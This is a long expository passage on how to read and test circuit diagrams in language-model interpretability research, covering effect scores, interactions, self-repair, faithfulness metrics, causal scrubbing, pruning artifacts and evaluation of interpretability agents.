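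Even the sign of an average effect can be misleading. When Wang zeroed both groups of heads in Pythia-410M on the other type of rule, the right label's average lead fell by 0.14, but accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. To see how this can happen, consider an invented example in which the right label trails by 0.05 on nine prompts and leads by 3 on a tenth. Removing a connection adds 0.1 to the lead on each of the nine and subtracts 2 on the tenth. The average lead falls by 0.11, but the model answers all ten prompts correctly instead of one. The connection therefore counts as helpful by average lead but harmful by accuracy. Reporting the share of prompts on which removal helps, alongside the average effect, would reveal such cases without adding another arrow to the graph.

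## What an arrow does and does not say

An arrow in a graph of effect scores represents the result of one experiment. For example, a score of +2.6 on the arrow from "Mary" to the final "to" means that removing this connection lowered the chosen metric by an average of 2.6, on the prompts tested and with the replacement value used.

An arrow in an attribution graph means something else, namely how much one feature adds to the input of the next.

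A head's measured effect can change a lot with the test conditions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested name-mover head 9.9 in two ways on the same 1,000 pairs of prompts. Corrupting the head in a normal run lowered the logit difference by 0.29. Restoring it in a run on the corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58. Head 9.9 ranked twelfth among GPT-2 small's 144 heads in the corruption test and first in the restoration test.

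The score also doesn't show what information passed along the connection. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba, a family of language models that carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They warn that the method identified connections the answer depended on, but not what those connections carried. In one Mamba-1 model, stopping the final token from reading its own position in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. A graph would show this as a strong red arrow, but the researchers found the result surprising and left the explanation to future work.

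Guessing what an arrow carries from the words at either end can be misleading. The arrow from the second "John" to "to" mainly carries the position of the first "John", although the words suggest that it carries the name. It took a separate experiment to show this, and any label describing what an arrow carries needs similar evidence.

### Why the scores don't add up

Suppose a model has a full score of 3, which depends on two connections, A and B. Let a be 1 if A is intact and 0 if it is missing, and let b be the same for B. If the connections are interchangeable, then:

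score = 3 × max(a, b)

Removing either A or B alone loses no points because the other still works. Both effect scores are therefore 0, and the graph has no arrow for either connection, even though removing both loses all 3 points.

If the model needs both connections, then:

score = 3 × a × b

Removing either connection now takes the score to zero, so each gets an effect score of 3. The two effect scores add up to 6, twice the model's original score of 3. A reader therefore can't treat the arrows as shares of the answer, even when their thickness suggests it.

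Researchers call the discrepancy an interaction. With s for the effect score:

interaction(A, B) = s(A and B together) − s(A) − s(B)

| How the model uses A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| it needs both | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The interaction is also the change in B's effect score when A is removed. B's score rises from 0 to 3 in the second row and falls from 3 to 0 in the third, where removing A has already caused the whole loss.

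Noising and denoising give opposite results in such cases, so Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends using both and keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* derives where interactions come from when two edges enter the same input of a component. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes that the two interventions make to that input, then for small changes:

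interaction ≈ −d₁ᵀ Q d₂

Q is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves as the input changes. (The minus sign appears because the paper subtracts in the opposite order from the effect score used here.) If the score changes linearly with the input, Q is zero and the effects add up. Basic edge attribution patching uses only first derivatives, so it has no term for interactions. Integrated gradients can capture some of the curvature, but it divides the result among single edges without showing which pairs interact.

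### Measured interactions

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares cutting a circuit's edges all at once with cutting them one at a time. It trains models further so that a task depends on a more concentrated set of edges. On the IOI task, cutting all the edges in the resulting circuits left a median accuracy of 52% across eight models, compared with 98% after cutting the same number of random edges. Yet a median of only 15% of the circuits' edges mattered when cut alone, and the median was 0% for circuits from models without the extra training. Scoring those edges one at a time could therefore produce an almost empty graph of a circuit that the model relies on.

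In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured interactions between attention heads rather than edges. They paired each S-inhibition head with each duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head in the circuit. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so each head mattered less once the other was corrupted. This fits what is known about the circuit, where the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the earlier heads.

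A positive interaction doesn't always mean that two heads can replace each other. Corrupting negative name-mover 10.7 normally gives an effect score of −1.25, but only −0.62 if S-inhibition head 8.6 is already corrupted. The interaction is therefore −0.62 − (−1.25) = +0.63, but head 10.7 depends on 8.6 to do much of its harm rather than substituting for it.

Interactions between large groups can be even bigger. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the known circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already corrupted, an interaction of −2.52. If these heads were drawn as one node, its arrow would be green in the first case and red in the second.

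Interactions may matter less in other settings. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured them for 184 pairs of important MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The summed interactions on each prompt correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with what single-neuron scores left unexplained. The paper treats the interactions as noise and keeps the sum of single-neuron scores as a first approximation. That may be reasonable for ranking neurons, but the measurements cover only pairs, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small involve larger groups.

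### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The name-movers copy "Mary" to the output, so removing all three should ruin the answer. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop of 11% in its version of the experiment, from 2.57 to 2.29, but this is still small for the heads that write the answer.

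Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal backup name-movers. Before the removal, four of these heads behaved much like ordinary name-movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly copied "John". Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name-movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single-head effects.

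This is self-repair, in which other components make up for one that has been removed. It makes single removals misleading in two ways. The working component gets a low score because something replaces it, and the backup gets a low score because it has not yet taken over. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made on that component in the intact model. To find backups, they measure each head's effect twice:

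growth = effect with the name-movers removed − effect with the name-movers intact

They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by this growth and checked how well the ranking separated the eight backups from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name-movers. Ranking heads by their growth after these removals scored only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers rather than to damage in general.

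Backup heads differ, though. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four that resemble name-movers had about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name-movers were working. Head 10.2 behaved more like a true backup, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they corrupted the name-movers. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, so its arrow would change from red to green. Gong and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution rather than the logit difference, which may be one reason their results look more uniform.

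Self-repair can even make backup heads score higher than the main heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching each group in GPT-2 small in the usual way gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name-movers only 0.14. The researchers then repeated the test while holding various later heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which heads to hold, the name-movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Holding heads fixed creates a state the model would not normally reach, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the name-movers are the main heads.

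In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less.

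In the middle layers, where these repair effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit. If a layer there adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, removing it might lower the logit by only 0.6. The repair was usually incomplete, so the arrow would become thinner but not disappear. McGrath and colleagues warn that the most important components may also be the ones whose removal the model withstands best.

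The cause of self-repair is uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backup components to form. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the effect extends beyond the IOI task to ordinary training text and occurs even when only one head is removed, though its size varies from head to head.

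### A chain of arrows may not be a causal chain

If a graph has an arrow from A to B and another from B to C, A does not necessarily affect C through B. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have survived without it.

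The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose that:

B = A

C = B − A

Raising A by 1 raises B by 1. Raising B by 1 while keeping A fixed raises C by 1. But raising A by 1 and letting B respond leaves C unchanged, because the direct effect of A cancels the effect through B. A graph that leaves out the direct arrow from A to C would show a chain of two positive arrows, even though the total effect of A on C is zero.

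Mueller gives two conditions that together guarantee that such a chain holds. Every path from A to C must pass through B, and A must be able to produce every value B can take. Attention heads and single features rarely meet these conditions because the residual stream provides many paths around them. The whole residual stream between two layers is such a bottleneck, but it is too large and varied to be a useful node. Mueller therefore advises treating each edge as a local relationship by default and assuming nothing about two nodes without a direct edge between them.

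A graph of token-to-token effect scores also doesn't show whether information flows along a chain of arrows. Each score measures a connection's effect on the final answer, so arrows from the first "John" to "went" and from "went" to the second "John" show that both connections matter, but not that the second passes on what the first delivered. The two connections could carry different information. The first might even affect the answer through another route, such as a direct connection from "went" to the end.

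A better test is to remove the first connection and measure the second one's effect again. If the second connection only passes on what the first delivered, its score should fall to zero. In the IOI circuit, the negative interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the heads before them are this kind of evidence. Path patching along the whole route gives more direct evidence, and Wang and colleagues had already used path patching to link neighbouring steps of the circuit.

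Mueller also warns against the opposite mistake of keeping only the components that clearly affect the final answer. An earlier graph of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no arrows into it. Mueller used the same method to trace what activated that feature instead of what affected the model's output. In the new graph, features for individual numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. These steps, missing from the original graph, explained how the model recognised a sequence. The new graph also contained features for citations, which probably reflected the sample of text more than the task, so tracing every local cause would soon make a graph unreadable.

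### Local and global cuts

The score of an edge between two heads also depends on where the researcher intervenes. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) compares two options in GPT-2 small. Both remove a signal, the paper's term for the part of one head's output that affects where a later head attends. A global intervention removes the signal from the first head's output, so every later component loses it. A local intervention removes it only from the input of one later head.

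The global intervention had the larger effect on some edges, presumably because several heads used the same signal. Where the local intervention had the larger effect, Franco and Crovella suggest that components in between can change the signal after a global cut, before it reaches the later head, while a local cut happens too late for them to do so.

Suppose that removing a signal everywhere lowers the logit difference by 0.8, while removing it only from the input to one name-mover head lowers it by 0.3. The 0.8 measures the signal's importance to the whole model, and the 0.3 measures its importance through that head. A graph that labels the arrow into the head with 0.8 therefore exaggerates that connection.

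Franco and Crovella also cut several edges at once. The effects of cutting parallel edges often added up, but the effects of cutting edges on the same path often did not. For example, globally cutting all the edges they had traced from heads 0.9 and 0.11 had a bigger effect than cutting either head's edges alone. Local cuts at the receiving heads had less effect, which they took as a sign that the model had other routes for the same task. The interventions usually changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the differences.

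### What a missing arrow can mean

A missing arrow is harder to interpret than a visible one, because several different situations look the same in the graph.

| Possible reason | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The connection has no effect on these prompts | See whether the score stays near zero under other interventions and when other connections are missing |
| Another route does the same job | Cut both routes together, or restore one in a corrupted run |
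| Later components compensate | Hold later heads at their normal outputs |
| Many weak connections share the work | Cut a group of tokens, edges or neighbouring layers together |
| Helpful and harmful effects cancel out | Score heads and prompts separately |
| The score fell below the cut-off | Look at the full list of scores |

McGrath and colleagues describe a case in which a component is active but has no overall effect, because a later one always erases its contribution. They compare this with self-repair using a small formula:

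y = x + f

Here x is the first component's output, which normally equals some value u, and f is the later component's response. With erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 when x is normal and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Removing x therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x produces the normal output under self-repair and contributes nothing under erasure. The later component's activity distinguishes the two cases, because it is active in the normal run under erasure but only after the removal under self-repair.

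Weak connections may be a more common reason for missing arrows than perfect substitutes. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a group of components in a large language model that all act at once and are each sufficient alone. Usually, several components each contribute something, so careful measurement should find a small effect for each. A cut-off for drawing arrows can then hide the whole group, because it drops every effect below a certain size.

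The number of layers blocked at once also affects the result. Endy and colleagues blocked connections in Mamba models over windows of 1 to 15 layers. Small windows generally had less effect because information could pass through neighbouring layers, so a missing arrow for one layer doesn't rule out a strong connection spread over several. Larger windows gave stronger results but showed less precisely where the information moved. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, so it is a much more drastic intervention there than in a large model.

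### How people read these graphs

No study seems to have directly tested whether people draw the right conclusions from circuit diagrams, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Research on making the diagrams readable has mostly used other evidence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features or neurons in a graph into larger nodes. The groups included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas question. They also scored as well as human-made groups on automated measures of interpretability, but this doesn't show that a person who looked at the finished graph would understand the model better.

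The closest experiment with readers, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested graphs of the explanations that a language model writes for its answers. Each node was a statement, and each edge showed that one statement supported or opposed another. The graphs did not represent anything inside the model.

In an online study, 204 people answered questions with the help of an AI's answer and rationale, shown as text or as a graph. On verbal reasoning questions, the graphs improved trust calibration, which is how well people's trust in the AI matched whether it deserved it. The benefit was larger on harder questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. But people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning questions, people found the graphs more engaging and helpful than text, but their trust was less well calibrated.

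People therefore preferred the format they did worse with on both kinds of question. *Graphionale* also cites earlier work on recommender systems in which people found graphs more intuitive, although text sometimes led to better understanding. Circuit diagrams have different content and usually more expert readers, so these results may not apply to them. The results are still a reason not to treat a reader's feeling of understanding as evidence that a diagram works.

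Before the main study, ten people tried an early version of the graphs and suggested improvements. Some were overwhelmed by the number of nodes, and one couldn't tell what the lines meant. Another suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. That limit allows at most 20 nodes, far fewer than many pruned attribution graphs contain. A circuit diagram that small would have to leave out or merge most of its nodes, so many arrows would be missing because the diagram was simplified, even where one part of the model does influence another.

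### A checklist for reading an arrow

1. Does the number measure an effect on the final answer, or on the next node?
2. Which prompts, replacement value and metric did the researchers use?
3. Did they cut the connection for one receiver or for every later component?
4. What evidence supports the description of what the connection carries?
5. Did they also cut the connection together with likely substitutes?
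6. If several arrows form a chain, did anyone test the whole chain?
7. If an arrow is missing, did anyone measure that connection, and what was the cut-off?

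## Testing whether a diagram matches the model

Each arrow in a diagram comes from one experiment, but a researcher who publishes the whole diagram claims that its components and connections are how the model does the task. Most tests of this claim compare outputs. Researchers switch off everything outside the diagram and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

But a circuit can match the model's answers without matching its computation. Suppose the right name comes first in every test prompt, as it does in the Mary and John sentence. A circuit that always outputs the first name would agree with GPT-2 small on almost all of these prompts, even though GPT-2 small works by detecting the repeated name. The two would differ mainly when the right name comes second. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", the circuit would output "John" instead of "Mary".

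Agreement on a single prompt is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit with only ten edges can match the model on one input but poorly in general, just as two different curves can cross at one point. Adding correct edges to such a circuit may worsen the match on that input while improving the circuit as a whole.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

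Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task against three standards. Let M be the full model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C work normally and all other heads output their averages. The MLPs stay intact, so the tests cover only the attention heads.

Faithfulness means that the circuit does the task about as well as the full model:

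faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit fell 13% short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A small gap means the circuit isn't missing an essential head, but the circuit may still omit a second route to the same answer. For example, if a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, a diagram of just one has a gap of zero.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

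incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, which should be small for every K in C

In the example of two identical circuits, let K be the whole circuit in the diagram. Removing K leaves nothing in the diagram, but the model still works using the other circuit, so the incompleteness is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. When they picked heads at random or removed a whole class, such as all the name-movers, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap between the scores as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The sets that caused these failures mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

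Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing the other heads in K first stops backup heads from hiding a name-mover's importance. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's score, so none had zero effect. But 1% is only about 0.04, so some heads contribute very little.

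Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name-movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which was better than the fuller circuit's. But its incompleteness was easier to show, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads hurt its performance much more than the full model's. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the diagram that leaves more out.

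### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Another check is whether a random set of edges of the same size would do as well as the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit beat all 100.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests. In one of its examples, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits. If that were true, the circuit would have only a 10% chance of winning each comparison, so two wins out of two would be enough to reject it at the 1% level. Researchers can set a higher standard by testing whether the circuit beats more than 90% of random ones. To pass at the usual 5% level, it would have to win 29 comparisons in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

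Even outperforming random circuits is weak evidence if those circuits barely affect the model's answer. Only 157 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges enter the logits, so a random set of 500 would contain two or three of them and could hardly affect the answer. Outperforming such a set shows that the choice of edges matters, but the chosen edges could still be wrong.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) combined this test with one for necessity. Khadka trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges, then tried it on seven tasks it had not seen in training. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on all seven. Removing the discovered circuits from the full model also reduced its performance to about zero, which rules out circuits that play no part in the real computation. However, necessity doesn't show that a circuit is specific to the task, because cutting every edge from the token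 embeddings would ruin performance on any task.

A circuit can pass these tests and still contain many unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* covers six published circuits and reports that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they matched the model.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests above check which components belong in a diagram. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to also test what each component does. A researcher first states what each component is supposed to compute. This hypothesis determines which internal values should be interchangeable, and the method swaps as many of them as possible at once.

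Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these swaps:

1. Replace A's output with its output for any input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace B's output with its output for any input whose second number is above 3. The input (8, 0, 4) won't do here.
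3. Replace C's output with its output for any input at all.
4. Apply the same rule to everything that feeds into A and B.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before.

In the Mary and John task, the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" and some information about the name itself. Researchers can test the claim that these heads carry only the position by replacing their output with their output for a sentence that has a different repeated name in the same place. The swap would have no effect if the claim were complete, but it should reduce the logit difference.

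Redwood Research first tried the method on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A score of 100% means the model's normal loss, and 0% means the loss when the labels are shuffled. Two partial explanations of the model scored 88% and 84%. The most detailed one scored only 72%, because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, and each swap can expose an error.

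The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer model. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers added details to the account, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation that has the right components but the wrong account of what they do. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a component that worsens the model's performance on the test prompts, such as a negative name-mover.

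The percentages are hard to interpret, too. A few months later, a researcher who helped develop the method wrote that they no longer knew whether such scores were good or bad. They described the results for the Mary and John task as mediocre, and later doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. They suggested judging explanations by what they help people do, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

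### Predictions about new inputs

Wang and colleagues had already tried this with three-sentence prompts. If GPT-2 small picks the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name should make it answer wrongly more often. The first sentence of each prompt introduces John and Mary, the second says that Mary had a good day, and the third stops just before naming the person John gave something to. For comparison, they used the same prompts with "John" in the second sentence.

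| Prompt | Average logit difference | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| extra sentence with the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| extra sentence with the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The comparison shows that the extra sentence itself did not cause the result. Ablation damage can't explain it either, because nobody altered the model's internal values.

A successful prediction rules out explanations that predict a different result, such as the rule that the model outputs the first name. But it supports the general idea of the circuit more than the individual arrows in the diagram. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't cover.

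### Readable circuits in weight-sparse models

Precise predictions are easier to derive from a small, simple circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to have such circuits by forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

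The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. A node in these circuits can be one neuron or one channel of an attention head or of the residual stream, so it is much smaller than a whole head. An edge is one nonzero weight.

To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches to minimise:

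task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

The output of a switched-off node was fixed at its average value. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. At the same loss, circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a comparable ordinary model.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

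Gao and colleagues also checked that removing the circuits from the intact model badly damaged its performance. Their most convincing test used two predictions about a circuit for closing nested lists. This circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should therefore make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. Both predictions held for the full model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

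*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have understandable roles on their own, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparse training makes models easier to read, but it doesn't show that a circuit found by pruning is the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other text was a much harder test than replacing them with averages.

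### How pruning can create a circuit

In 2026 a researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits again looked interpretable. But four tests suggested that the circuits didn't match what the original models were doing.

The first test used a nonsense task. The models normally continue a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Rita with "she". The researcher instead pruned a model to output "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The resulting circuit was more than 95% accurate with only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other purposes. Finding a small, accurate circuit therefore doesn't show that the model already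 contained it.

The second problem was that the pruned circuit left out how the original model found the name. On the pronoun task, an attention head in the original model attended strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned model the same head attended equally to every word. The head still worked because the remaining nodes carried a signal only at names, so averaging over the whole sentence picked up nothing else.

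Third, some nodes changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original, its activity at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on the pruned model would be wrong for both nodes in the original.

The fourth test was on new inputs. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", for Leo. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so either of two rules would work:

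- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. If Jose replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The original model was right 81% of the time on such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the pruning task. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts. Pruning had often found the wrong rule, and which rule it found depended on chance.

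The rescaling before the final logits may partly explain this. When pruning removes most nodes, the residual stream becomes smaller, so the model scales it up more. A few nodes that originally had a weak effect can then produce a confident answer. Fixing the scale at its original value led to larger circuits, which did better on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

The researcher blamed the pruning method, not sparse training. The results don't show that sparse models are a bad idea, or that every circuit Gao and colleagues drew is wrong. Their nested-list circuit, for example, correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with averages, whereas the replication used zeros because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for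 a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

One reader proposed that researchers could remove random subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. This remedy also applies to other kinds of circuit. Suppose that two outside components change the score by +2 and −2. Removing both has no effect, so the circuit looks complete. Removing a random half of the outside components will often remove only one of the two and change the score by 2, which prevents pruning from exploiting the cancellation.

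A stricter version of the test would search for the most damaging subset. An unrestricted search could break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise. Using the same subset for a whole batch of prompts could prevent this.

### Models with known circuits

The original mechanism was unknown in these experiments, so it is hard to say exactly where a circuit is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose mechanism they know. Tracr compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. InterpBench is a collection of partly artificial transformers, each with a specified circuit.

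Tests on such models can show that a discovery method fails even when the correct circuit is known, as when the cross-layer transcoder skipped a step in the hand-built network. Success is less informative, because a method that recovers an artificial circuit may still fail on the messier mechanisms of a model trained on ordinary text.

Even a known circuit can be hard to express as a graph. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that copying the listed edges of an InterpBench circuit could leave out part of its computation. In one case the list had 30 edges, but reproducing the circuit's behaviour in their edge-based test took 587.

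### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. They wanted to know whether it can rank a worse circuit above a better one of the same size. For each circuit S, they measured two things:

F(S) = −average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, on 100 prompts

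Q(S) = share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the full model's answer

On the Greater-Than task, Q instead counted years that were late enough. A pair was misranked if circuit B had the higher Q but circuit W had the higher F. When measuring Q, Geng and colleagues always replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For F, they also tried averages and zeros.

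They first made circuits by swapping some edges or heads of a known circuit for others, so that no search method was involved. With values from other prompts, F misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the four published tasks. With zeros, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on the Greater-Than task, which is worse than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

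They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four published tasks, with the average loss in Q in brackets.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
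| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

Most of the losses in the middle column are small. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings may be due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts, or to KL divergence measuring whole distributions while Q counts answers. But others were serious errors. In the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the published tasks with values from other prompts involved a loss of at least five points. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence didn't solve the problem.

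Geng and colleagues think the cause is that the components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it. Replacing those signals changes what the components compute, and one circuit may be disrupted less than another for reasons unrelated to the original mechanism.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They then restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 of the 100 pairs, a selection corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

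This is good evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to misranking, at least in pairs chosen because the error persisted. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit itself couldn't compute. Q is also an imperfect standard because it measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's answers, and even a circuit with a perfect Q may use a different mechanism from the model's.

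The results matter most when someone uses a faithfulness score to choose between similar circuits. A slightly higher score is weak evidence for preferring one circuit, especially if the test replaced missing signals with zeros.

### Agreement with a published circuit

Researchers often support a new method by showing that it rediscovers known circuits. On six of Khadka's unfamiliar tasks, the program's circuits contained 42 of the 44 attention heads named in earlier studies. Khadka argues that this is evidence of a real mechanism because people had identified those heads independently of the program's training score.

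The match makes it less likely that the program merely exploited its score. However, its circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to include a large share of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The program also chose from edges that EAP-IG had ranked highly. The earlier studies used similar interventions, so their results and the program's could share the same errors. One published circuit that Geng and colleagues tested, for completing Python documentation, gave the full model's answer on only 34% of prompts.

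Agreement is even weaker evidence if the tool may have memorised the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant from the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The assistant received the components of a known circuit, ran experiments on them and described what each one did. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched the assistant's descriptions to those in the original studies. The assistant did fairly well on six circuits.

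When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed all three name-movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original terms. Its answers also contained mistakes, so an imperfect match doesn't rule out recall.

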